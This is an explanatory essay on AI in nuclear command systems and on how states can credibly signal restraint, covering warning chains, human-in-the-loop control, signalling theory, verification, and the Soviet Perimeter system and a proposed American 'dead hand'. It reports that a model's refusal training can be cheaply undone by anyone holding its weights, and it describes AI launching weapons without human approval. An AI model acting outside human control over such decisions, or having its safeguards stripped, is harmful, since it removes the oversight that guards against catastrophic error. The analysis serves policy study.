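# How States Can Credibly Signal Their Use of AI in Nuclear Forces

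## Where AI enters nuclear command systems, and why rivals want to know

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, sensors, computers and links that warn a state of attack, support its leader's decision and carry orders to its nuclear forces. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states runs some system of this kind, and several are modernising theirs while artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through the rest of their armed forces. Satellites can photograph and count a rival's missile silos but not its software, so a government worried about a rival's nuclear AI must rely mostly on what the rival chooses to say. Credible signalling means giving rivals evidence, or putting something of one's own at risk, so that they have reason to believe what a state says about AI in its nuclear forces.

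The American nuclear command system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Together they have to meet what Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the always/never rule: weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and never without that order. These two demands are in tension, because a network that can deliver an order under any conditions may also deliver a false one.

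Nuclear command systems vary by country. Russia's is old and sprawling, like America's. China has a simpler network with less Cold War hardware to replace, which lets it adopt modern technology faster, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). India and Pakistan keep command close to the political leadership.

### From sensor to launch

If missiles are launched at the United States, satellites detect the heat of their engines within minutes and ground radars then track them in mid-flight, as *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in less than thirty minutes. Warning computers automatically generate an alert when readings cross preset thresholds, but American practice requires agreement between at least two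 independent sensor systems that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Officers at command centres like the one in the Pentagon then assess the warning. Senior commanders confer with the president, who alone can order a launch. The order goes out by landline, radio, satellite and command aircraft to crews in silos, submarines and bombers.

Software already does much of this work. Saltini and colleagues list programs that merge raw sensor feeds, report the readiness of forces, lay out options for commanders and compose authenticated launch messages once a human has decided. The AI used in NC3 since the Cold War mostly follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Today's deep-learning models learn from data instead, and even their makers often cannot say why one gave a particular answer. A government that reports "AI" in its nuclear forces could mean either kind.

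Analysts usually sort the newer possible uses of AI into three functions. One is strategic warning, in which a model could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to distinguish a real launch from a decoy or a false reading from a faulty sensor. In 2024, for example, the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*).

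Decision support covers the period between the warning and the order. A model could summarise the situation, predict how an enemy would answer each possible response, and recommend one. In targeting, planners have traditionally worked from fixed flight profiles and prepared options. An adaptive system would keep generating and re-ranking strike options as intelligence arrived, so a mobile launcher might move up the list minutes after a satellite spotted it. These functions feed one another, so a mistake in the warning data can pass into the advice and then into the target list.

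AI can also route messages around damaged links and monitor the network for intruders. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a study of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, rates message routing as much less risky than decision support. A leader needs to understand why a program recommends a strike, but nobody needs to understand why it chose one cable over another.

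### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

A human is in the loop when a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. The standard nuclear example is the launch of an American missile, which requires the president's order. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In a hypothetical nuclear example, software would reassign missiles to new targets as intelligence came in, and an officer monitoring it could cancel any change. Under full automation, no person approves or supervises the action. A machine that fired missiles based on its own reading of sensor data would be fully automated. The Soviet Perimeter system, a means of sending launch orders after the leadership had died, came close to this.

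These labels apply to individual actions, so one NC3 system can contain all of them. A president may be in the loop for the launch order even though software upstream has already classified sensor readings as a missile without human supervision. The phrase diplomats prefer, "human control", does little to distinguish these arrangements. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, points out that one government may equate it with a human in the loop and another with a human on the loop, and that states have not yet specified which actions must remain under human control.

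### Why minutes matter

Nuclear deterrence relies on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. Submarines at sea and mobile launchers serve this purpose best because they are hard to find. Silos are in fixed locations that an attacker knows, so a state that fears losing them can adopt launch on warning, a posture that lets it fire its missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands.

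The United States keeps this option for its silo-based missiles, though its officials usually call it "launch under attack". Outside analysts describe Russia's posture in the same terms. Washington has claimed that China may be moving that way, citing its new silos. In 2020, a retired colonel of China's rocket force put the country's nuclear reaction time at "within a few minutes".

If a missile takes thirty minutes to arrive, the leader of the targeted state has far less than that to decide how to respond. Satellites must first report the launch and radars must confirm it, and any order must reach the crews in time for them to get their missiles clear. Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the leader may be left with "mere minutes", though in other kinds of crisis a leader could have days or weeks. Between neighbours, there can be almost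 no time. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that during the May 2025 fighting with India, his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

The best case for AI in warning systems is that software that confirms or dismisses a launch two minutes sooner gives the leader two more minutes to think. But if planners use the saved time to cut a step in which officers questioned the data, the leader has no more time than before and one fewer human check.

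### What a human check can catch

In September 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated satellite warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged the report false and told his superiors so. He later said that the handful of missiles on his screen was too few to be the start of a real first strike, and that he distrusted the system because it was still new.

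Petrov had no power to launch nuclear weapons. He worked at the assessment stage, well before the Soviet leadership would decide whether to launch, so a promise to keep humans in control of only that final decision would still have allowed a machine to replace him.

Oko's error was a false positive, an alarm without an attack. A false negative is an attack the system misses. Designers can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other, and states differ in which they fear more. A government that expects a stealthy strike on its small arsenal will worry more about missing an attack, and Su and colleagues note that this worry can push states towards faster and wider use of AI.

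A hypothetical example shows how much the second sensor matters. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and a sensor catches 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the sensor sounds an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 1 per cent, because false alarms are far more common than attacks. If a second sensor with the same record and wholly independent errors also sounds an alarm, the chance rises to about 99 per cent.

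If both channels use the same AI model, and one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms therefore also appears on the second, the 99 per cent drops to about 9 per cent. Experts in the tabletop nuclear crisis exercises for Saltini's study seem to have reached the same conclusion by instinct. They stressed the value of separate warning systems that do not all draw on the same AI data.

Political tension also affects how leaders interpret an alarm. If tension has already persuaded a leader that the day's risk of attack is one in a thousand, a single alarm from that first sensor looks about 91 per cent likely to be real, even though the sensor is no more accurate than before. Political judgement of the kind Petrov supplied has to come from outside the sensor.

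Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, threatens this sort of check. An officer with full authority over a decision can still approve whatever appears on the screen. The evidence from Saltini's exercises is mixed. Younger participants tended to trust the AI, but many players went back to traditional systems under pressure, and players were more likely to believe the AI when it agreed with them. The participants were analysts, officials and industry people in a fictional crisis, so the results are weak evidence of how a president would behave. They do suggest that a human check can fail because people trust the AI too much or too little. Either problem will be hard to correct through experience, because there have been very few nuclear crises on which to train or test a model.

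### What is publicly known about current use

The firmest recent evidence comes from the United States. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, told Congress that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". The stated purpose was to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball 2026) quotes the testimony. A year earlier Correll's predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, had said the command "will use" AI to speed up human decision-making.

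The change of tense is significant because as late as September 2025, Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Correll's sentence does not quite refute that, because Strategic Command's mission is wider than NC3. The quoted words could describe a model that sorts satellite images for planners or one inside the missile-warning chain, and a foreign government could not tell which from the words alone.

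Other American evidence points to slow progress. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, though they named NC3 cybersecurity as one area of movement. Agahi reports that early warning remains semi-automated, with people interpreting the data, and that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for tools to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data. Northrop Grumman's software was still in development when last described.

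Saltini and colleagues go further and call it "highly likely" that advanced AI is already entering NC3. They infer this from Strategic Command's stated priorities and from agreements between AI companies and the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The agreements are weak evidence, because research at a weapons laboratory is far removed from the warning and launch chain.

Saltini's November 2023 survey separates official statements from expert opinion for the other four recognised nuclear powers. The survey is three years old, and many of the official statements are about military AI in general.

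| State | What official sources have said | What rests on experts or inference |
|---|---|---|
| China | Strategic early warning needs improvement; AI has value for command decisions, targeting and missile guidance | A growing sensor network could support launch on warning, but Su and colleagues report no direct association with AI so far |
| Russia | The survey's comparison cites no official source | AI already helps to guard sites and supports day-to-day decisions; it might later help to transmit launch orders |
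| Britain | AI is useful for data fusion, planning and target detection, with no explicit nuclear link | AI could detect threats and predict enemy actions |
| France | AI is useful for early warning, planning and target detection | AI could improve strike precision, though the technology still looks too immature for nuclear doctrine |

Only the Russian row describes AI already at work, and there the information comes from experts rather than from Moscow.

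Even insiders would struggle to say exactly which systems count as "nuclear AI". Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, and Shanahan warns that AI in neighbouring intelligence systems could shape a nuclear decision without the leader knowing. An AI contract for ordinary military data may therefore look to other countries like a change in nuclear command.

### How rivals respond to what they cannot see

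A foreign defence ministry sees a rival's speeches, budgets and contracts and has to plan for what they might mean. If it underrates the rival's software, it could lose its deterrent, while overrating it costs money and adds some danger, so planners have a strong reason to assume the worst. Shanahan argues that the perception of AI in a rival's nuclear command, or of reduced human oversight, could be destabilising, whether or not it is accurate.

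A May 2024 paper from the US Lawrence Livermore laboratory argued for road-mobile missiles because AI and better sensors may expose American submarines. In 2018, Chinese scholars at Tsinghua University had written that China and Russia feared American technology for tracking mobile launchers would, once mature, threaten their ability to retaliate. Both arguments were prompted by capabilities that might arrive later. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, warns that such fears could lead a state to enlarge its arsenal or, in a crisis, to strike first. New START, the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026.

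Building more weapons is a slow response. A state can raise its alert level far more quickly by moving to launch on warning, or it can automate more of its own system to keep pace. Su and colleagues see the 30 to 45 seconds of May 2025 as an incentive for Pakistan to automate.

Any of these steps gives the first state new grounds for suspicion. Launch on warning, in particular, makes a country rely more on warning software that its rival cannot inspect, which gives the rival the same reason to shorten its own reaction time. The first state may have installed only a tool for sorting data, but it would still need a way to prove that.

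## What makes a promise between rivals believable

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Saltini and Pan report in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024). Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk, because a government that planned to automate its launch orders the following year could make it as easily as one that meant it. A costly signal is an act that is less burdensome for a sincere state, which intends to keep its promise, than for an insincere one, which wants to be believed but intends to break it. Seeing the act therefore gives a rival some evidence of which kind of state it faces.

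### Signals, indices and tied hands

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew an early version of this distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He separated signals, which an actor can easily send whatever it intends, from indices, which observers trust because they are hard to fake. The profile *Robert Jervis* explains that an index is too costly, or too integral to what the actor is, to serve as a disguise. Later scholars renamed the pair cheap talk and costly signals, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jervis, Robert*. A defence minister's speech about human control is a signal in Jervis's sense. The number of officers on shift at a warning centre, if a rival can learn it, is closer to an index, since a state that has given their work to a machine has little reason to keep paying them.

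Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that the economist Thomas Schelling asked in the 1950s how the United States could credibly threaten a nuclear war that would destroy it too. Schelling's answer was that a state could tie its own hands by making it impossible or ruinous to back down. The extreme case is a machine that retaliates by itself, so a state that promises human control gives up one way of making its nuclear threats believable.

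*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) uses a formal game to model two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs by spending money up front that cannot be recovered, for instance on mobilising troops, or tie hands by arranging to suffer later for failing to follow through. The usual example of tying hands is a public commitment that voters would punish the leader for abandoning, a penalty known as audience costs. In the solution to the game, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, even though this makes war more likely. Tying hands is attractive because the penalty falls only on leaders who go back on their word.

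### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Fearon studied leaders who want to show that they would fight, but a state that promises to keep AI out of launch decisions wants to show that it is less dangerous than its rival fears. In 2000 Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, modelled this kind of reassurance as a question of trust between two states, each unsure whether the other wants to cooperate or to exploit it. One state can make a concession that would hurt it if the other took advantage. Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. He applied the model to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's strategy of reassurance at the end of the Cold War.

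Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that signals of reassurance are systematically harder to send than signals of resolve. An honest state that threatens war can buy weapons it expects to use, so it benefits from some of the spending. But if it honestly wants to reassure a rival and disarms, it becomes more exposed to everyone, including third parties it never meant to reassure. The same would hold for nuclear AI. If India gave up an AI warning tool to reassure Pakistan, it would also lose the tool's help against China.

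Yoder adds that a state growing in power has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans for later, so rivals learn little from its good behaviour. Motives are also hard to read. China's push for control of the South China Sea could be about natural resources and national identity, which matter little to Washington, or about military power and trade routes, which matter a great deal. Similarly, if a government bought faster warning software, rivals couldn't tell from the purchase whether it wanted to give its leader more time to think or to make launch on warning practical.

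Tying hands is also weaker for promises than for threats. A public that would punish its president for backing down from a threat may not care if the president breaks a promise to an enemy. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, and others that found none for assurances. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. Allies might punish a broken promise instead, but only if they dislike it and could credibly take their cooperation elsewhere.

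### Four ways to pay

Of Fearon's two mechanisms, sunk costs come early and do not depend on what the state does later, while tied-hands costs come late and do depend on it. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that timing and dependence on later actions can combine in four ways, and named the two combinations Fearon's mechanisms leave out.

Instalment costs fall due later, whatever the state does. An American nuclear base abroad involves both sunk and instalment costs, since the building cost is sunk and the running cost is paid in instalments. Quek puts the specialised infrastructure for nuclear weapons at existing European airbases at $384 million in total, and estimates the upkeep of a single base with 20 warheads at about $260 million a year. Instalments are less convincing than money already spent because a rival has to guess whether the payments will continue.

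A state incurs reducible costs up front but recovers some of them if it does what it said it would. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported that Washington had ordered hospitals to prepare for casualties. Such preparation costs money immediately and benefits the state only if war comes. The report reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, shortly before he wrote his 26 October letter proposing a peaceful settlement. It was one of several alarming reports that day, so nobody can say how much it influenced the letter.

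Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The table lists some of their examples, which concern AI in general, alongside hypothetical nuclear ones.

| Mechanism | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise lower the bill? | Hypothetical nuclear example | AI example from CSET |
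|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Paying for a one-off trial of warning software in front of foreign officers | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Funding a permanent office to answer rivals' questions about nuclear software | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, some of the money comes back | Training officers to assess warnings by hand, which is wasted if software replaces them | Investment in AI models whose reasoning people can follow |
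| Tying hands | Later | Yes, to nothing | Promising allies in public that no software will recommend a launch | Public policy statements and votes in international bodies |

Real cases usually combine these. Training the officers also commits the state to paying their salaries for years, and announcing the training puts the state's reputation at stake.

CSET's study lays out policy options but does not test whether any of them persuades a rival. Its three case studies cover military AI, governments' talk of "democratic AI", and companies' release of large language models. It defines a costly signal as one whose sender bears a cost for backing down, which fits tying hands well but leaves out costs that a state bears whether or not it backs down. Some of the examples are also less costly than the label suggests. A policy statement ties a government's hands only if somebody would notice a breach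 and make the government regret it, and is otherwise cheap talk.

The study is more useful on the side effects of signalling. American statements about democratic AI may alienate partners who do not share democratic values, and they invite charges of hypocrisy. Disclosing information to send a signal can conflict with security, which is a serious constraint in nuclear command. Private companies lead much of AI development and may send signals that contradict their government's.

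### When a signal separates the sincere from the insincere

Suppose that being believed is worth B to a state, perhaps because its rival then builds fewer missiles or keeps them at lower alert. A signal separates sincere states from insincere ones if an insincere state would lose more than B by sending it and a sincere state would lose less than B. Only the sincere state will then send it. As Yoder points out, the sincere state need not lose anything, as long as an insincere one would.

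Sunk costs meet this condition only in some circumstances, because sincere and insincere states pay the same amount. If being believed is worth 10 to a sincere state and 6 to an insincere one, a signal costing 8 tells them apart. If the values are reversed, no sunk cost can do so, because any cost high enough to deter the insincere state also deters the sincere one. Patell and Guest think the second case is likely in the situation they study, where the United States acquires AI so powerful that it could threaten other countries' survival. An aggressive government would gain most from being left alone until it was ready, so it would pay any sunk or instalment cost that a peaceful government would. A state would gain far less by cheating on a promise about nuclear software, so their pessimism applies only in part.

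Tying hands works differently because the penalty depends on whether the state keeps its promise. As an illustration in arbitrary units, suppose a state gains B = 10 from a false promise and loses L = 40 if the breach is exposed. If the chance of exposure is p, an insincere state expects to lose 40p, so lying stops being worthwhile once p exceeds B/L = 0.25. At p = 0.1, the state expects to lose 4 and comes out 6 ahead. At p = 0.3, it expects to lose 12, which leaves it 2 worse off than if it had promised nothing.

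Rivals can also accuse an honest state by mistake. If the probability of a false accusation is 0.05 and the accusation does the same damage of 40, the state expects to lose 2. It still gains 8 by making the promise, so it does.

False accusations also limit how far a heavier penalty can make up for poor detection. At p = 0.1, the penalty must exceed 100 to deter the liar, but above 200 the 5 per cent risk of a false accusation would deter the honest state too. At p = 0.3, the workable range is wider, roughly 33 to 200. If rivals accuse honest states as often as they catch dishonest ones, no penalty works. This is a concern for nuclear AI because on shared networks a rival could easily mistake a permitted conventional tool for a forbidden nuclear one.

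The penalty can also change what a state does after it has promised. Suppose a state would like to use a forbidden AI function and values it at 6. It has three choices, with these payoffs:

| Choice | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make no promise and use the function | 6 | 6 |
| Promise and comply | 8 | 8 |
| Promise and cheat | 12 | 4 |

The state promises and cheats when detection is weak, but it complies with its promise when detection is better, even though it would still like to have the function. If it valued the function at 9 instead, it would make no promise under better detection, and its silence would be informative. A rival can accept either compliance or silence. It does not need to know whether a government is honest if cheating would leave that government worse off.

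When p is 0.1, both sincere and insincere states make the promise, so a rival learns nothing from hearing it. A rival that understands this will not reward any state for making the promise, and the sincere state loses the benefit it expected. A sincere state therefore has a selfish reason to make it easier for rivals to catch it if it breaks the promise.

### Why software weakens a promise

Arms control has usually dealt with objects that are large and slow to replace. A state that blows up a missile silo can reverse this only by building another one, which takes a long time and is visible from space. In the example, suppose rebuilding means a loss of 8. Even with p at 0.1, a cheat would expect to lose 4 from exposure and 8 from construction, a total of 12 for a benefit of 10. The loss from rebuilding lets the promise hold up without good detection.

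Software offers neither protection. A technician could restore a deleted function from a backup overnight, without any change visible to a satellite. Because the cost of reversal is near zero, the promise depends entirely on p, which is low for the same reason that the cost is low. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists the difficulty of verifying international limits on AI among the main problems in the field, and includes a role for limits that states impose on themselves.

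Even a successful inspection would go out of date. Patell and Guest note that developers commonly train AI models to refuse certain requests, and that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo this training. A state would have to show that its model had the right restrictions on the day of the inspection, that nobody had altered the model since, and that the state had no second, undeclared system. Proving the absence of any weapon is difficult, and it is harder when the weapon fits on a disk. Later sections discuss how inspectors might raise p.

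The temptation to cheat also varies over time. The think tank CNAS warned in *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023) that commitments like Washington's 2022 pledge to keep a human in the loop depend on time and circumstance. In the example, the state that complies at p = 0.3 would start to cheat once the forbidden function became worth more than 10 to it. A crisis could raise the function's value that far within hours if leaders came to fear that their officers were too slow. A state can switch on software in that time, though it could not rebuild a silo. Exposure might also come too late to matter, which would lower the effective value of p even further.

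Leaders also change, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. In the standard models a state's intentions stay fixed, but a new government can inherit a promise it would never have made. One response would be to tie the promise to something that changes more slowly than code, such as the staff of a warning centre. A centre needs trained analysts to work without automation, and it cannot easily return to manual work once it has dismissed them. Rivals can therefore learn something from whether a state keeps its analysts, although it could keep them and install the software too.

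Patell and Guest also suggest a form of reducible cost that does not rely on anyone's reputation. A state would place valuable assets in escrow, recover them if it kept its promise and forfeit them if it did not. In the example, a deposit of 40 would serve the same purpose as L. Escrow would not change p, however, because somebody would still have to establish that a breach had occurred. They admit that the idea is far outside normal policy.

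### What cheap talk can still convey

Some scholars think this theory underestimates how much words alone can influence a rival. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes a private message that required no sacrifice from its sender and seems to have changed a great power's plans. In the 1870s, Russia's tsar expected Germany to stay neutral if Russia attacked Austria. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, let him know that Germany needed Austria and would not allow its destruction. A Russian diplomat later wrote that this was why Russia had dropped the idea of declaring war.

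A statement that requires no sacrifice to make can still be informative if the speaker would lose something by lying. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) studies states that bargain over two issues at once. A state that says it cares most about one issue weakens its claim to the other, so it has a reason to tell the truth. Yoder accepts this for bargaining but doubts that it helps with reassurance, where a hostile state gains by misdescribing its priorities. For example, Nazi Germany told the Allies in the 1930s that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans.

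Nuclear rivals share some interests. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites the Biden–Xi statement as evidence that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid inadvertent war. If China warned the United States that a software upgrade might cause odd readings from one of its radars that night, Washington would have good reason to believe it, because a false warning would gain China little and failing to warn could endanger both countries. Washington would have less reason to believe a Chinese statement that no software ranks China's nuclear targets, since China might want Washington to believe it even if it were untrue. A government can therefore be believable on one subject and not on another, even if it gives up nothing to make either statement.

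Repetition makes a promise slightly more believable. Patell and Guest argue that officials who keep stressing the same aims over years provide noisy evidence of what their government wants, and that continuing talks can show whether those aims have changed. They see diplomacy as a complement to measures that require greater sacrifice.

Reiter raises a different objection, that states are rarely willing to tie their hands because leaders dread being dragged into the wrong war. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language flexible enough to let a member stay out of a fight, and that states prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to change their minds. His evidence concerns promises to go to war, and he does not claim that it applies to other fields. A government that promises restraint instead risks losing a capability it may later need. Still, governments that write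 escape clauses into their alliances would probably write them into promises about nuclear software too, and an undefined phrase such as "human control" already works as one.

### How people read costly signals

The theory also assumes that the receiver understands the price. Quek tested this in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults recruited online. All of them read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. Each person saw one of the four mechanisms, with a cost to Country X of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows:

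| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made threats more believable under three of the mechanisms. For instalment costs, the difference between high cost and no cost was small enough to be due to chance. Low costs made threats more believable than free ones only when the costs were reducible. Their failure to help under the other mechanisms fits Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve.

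Quek's experiment is better evidence that large costs impress people than that one mechanism beats the others. Quek concludes that reducible costs are unusual in working even when they are low, but the table gives some reason for caution. The four "no cost" conditions all describe a threat that costs nothing, yet their ratings run from 3.11 to 4.45, so wording alone seems to have changed people's ratings a good deal. That gap of 1.34 is larger than the effect of moving from no cost to high cost under any mechanism except reducible costs. Reducible costs also started from the lowest rating. At low cost they scored slightly below tying hands, and at high cost the two were almost equal.

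Costless threats were often effective in these studies. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 per cent of the people who read about a costless threat found it credible. In earlier games that Quek ran for real money, costless threats deterred 51 per cent of online players and 56 per cent of players in a laboratory at MIT. Players in those games whom Quek had randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but their opponents were just as likely to back down whether or not they saw this signal.

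Real decision-makers may read signals better. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved a state appeared to leaders and the public. But Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial part in any of them.

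All these experiments tested threats of force, and the experimenter stated the signal's cost or made it plain. A foreign ministry judging a promise about nuclear software would have to work out the cost for itself, often from a budget line or a speech in another language. If opponents in a simple game for money can overlook a cost they are shown, a government that sends a costly signal should probably also explain to its rival what it has given up and what it would lose by cheating.

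## Deciding whether to signal restraint, automation or nothing

A government that can signal credibly must still decide what to signal. It can promise restraint by keeping people in control of some or all nuclear decisions, let rivals know that a machine will carry out its threats, or say nothing. The choice depends largely on how much a state would gain from automating if its rival did not.

### The case for restraint

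Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could become more likely to attack only because each fears what the other fears. For example, suppose each of two states starts with a 2 per cent chance of launching by mistake in a crisis. Frightened officers believe alarms more readily, so suppose fear adds half of the other state's chance to that 2 per cent. Both chances then settle at 4 per cent. If fear adds four-fifths instead of half, they settle at 10 per cent.

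If one state cuts its own 2 per cent to zero and the other believes it has done so, the other state's chance of a mistaken launch falls from 10 per cent to under 6. The first state therefore has a selfish reason for restraint, because it makes its rival less dangerous.

AI could raise both numbers in this example. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could speed up escalation and flood leaders with information. Depp and Scharre argued in War on the Rocks in 2024 that automated systems often lack the contextual understanding that Petrov used in 1983. A believable promise that officers will assess every warning would address both concerns.

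Restraint might also slow a race to automate, depending on why states are racing. The table gives hypothetical payoffs to one state.

| | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 10 | 2 |
| This state automates | 7 | 5 |

This state does better by holding back if it puts the chance of its rival's restraint above 50 per cent, and by automating if it puts it below. A signal that raised its estimate from 40 to 60 per cent would therefore change its choice. But if an automated state could bully a restrained one, raising the payoff from automating against a restrained rival from 7 to 12, automating would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A rival that promised restraint would only make itself easier to bully. The case for automation is essentially a claim that this payoff is closer to 12 than to 7.

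A state can promise not to automate launch decisions and still use AI for other tasks. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) opposes automated launch but wants more AI in intelligence analysis. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis ended. If software had linked them sooner, Washington would have had evidence of nuclear warheads in Cuba while it was still planning to bomb and invade the island.

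### Why removing people can make a threat believable

Besides tying hands, Schelling proposed another way to make the threat of a ruinous war credible, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960). If two climbers are roped together, neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can edge closer to the drop, where he might slip.

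Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war, and a disputed territory is worth 15 to its defender and 10 to an attacker. The defender would never choose certain war to keep the territory, but it would accept a 12 per cent risk of war, because the average loss of 12 is less than 15. The attacker would rather give up the territory than run the same risk, because the territory is worth only 10 to it.

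A launch computer goes further by turning a risk into a near certainty. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) points out that a computer does not factor in how ruinous a nuclear strike would be unless somebody programs it to. The paper compares automation to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, where the first driver to swerve loses.

An automated threat is weaker if the machine might fire by mistake. Suppose the machine has a 12 per cent chance of launching if the attacker advances and a 5 per cent chance if the attacker stays at home. Staying at home avoids only 7 percentage points of risk, worth 7 to the attacker, and gives up a prize worth 10, so the attacker will advance. An automated threat has to be reliable as well as frightening, and the rival has to know that it is.

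### Perimeter, the secret deterrent

The Soviet Union built the closest thing to such a machine, a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. An interview broadcast by KPBS (2009) dates it to 1984, and Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* gives 1985 as the year it entered service.

In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, someone first had to switch the system on. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If it found none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Beudot says that three duty officers staffed the bunker and that, in the last step, command missiles would fly overhead and broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles.

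Accounts differ on whether the officers had a choice about launching. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, cites interviews suggesting there may have been a system that needed no human, and The Moscow Times (2020) refers to reports of automatic launches. If the officers did have a choice, Perimeter delegated the decision to people who had survived the attack.

Moscow kept all this secret, which is odd for a deterrent, since a threat cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. When the journalist Nicholas Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*

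Smith reports Thompson's explanation that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who sees a doubtful warning and fears losing the power to retaliate has a reason to fire at once. If retaliation will happen anyway, he can wait to find out whether the missiles are real. Secrecy may also have protected the bunker from attack, though that is a guess. In either case, Moscow gave up some deterrence by keeping Perimeter secret. It also gave up some reassurance, because American planners would have had less reason to fear a hasty launch if they had known that Soviet leaders could wait.

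### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed going further than the Soviet Union had. They argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that new weapons were taking away the time a president needs to decide. Soviet bombers took hours to arrive in the 1950s, but a submarine's missiles take about 15 minutes and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes.

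Under their scheme, the president would decide in advance which response fits which attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose from the approved responses and direct the launch. Perimeter required explosions and a lost communications link before a launch, but this system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, so a convincing false alarm might trigger it.

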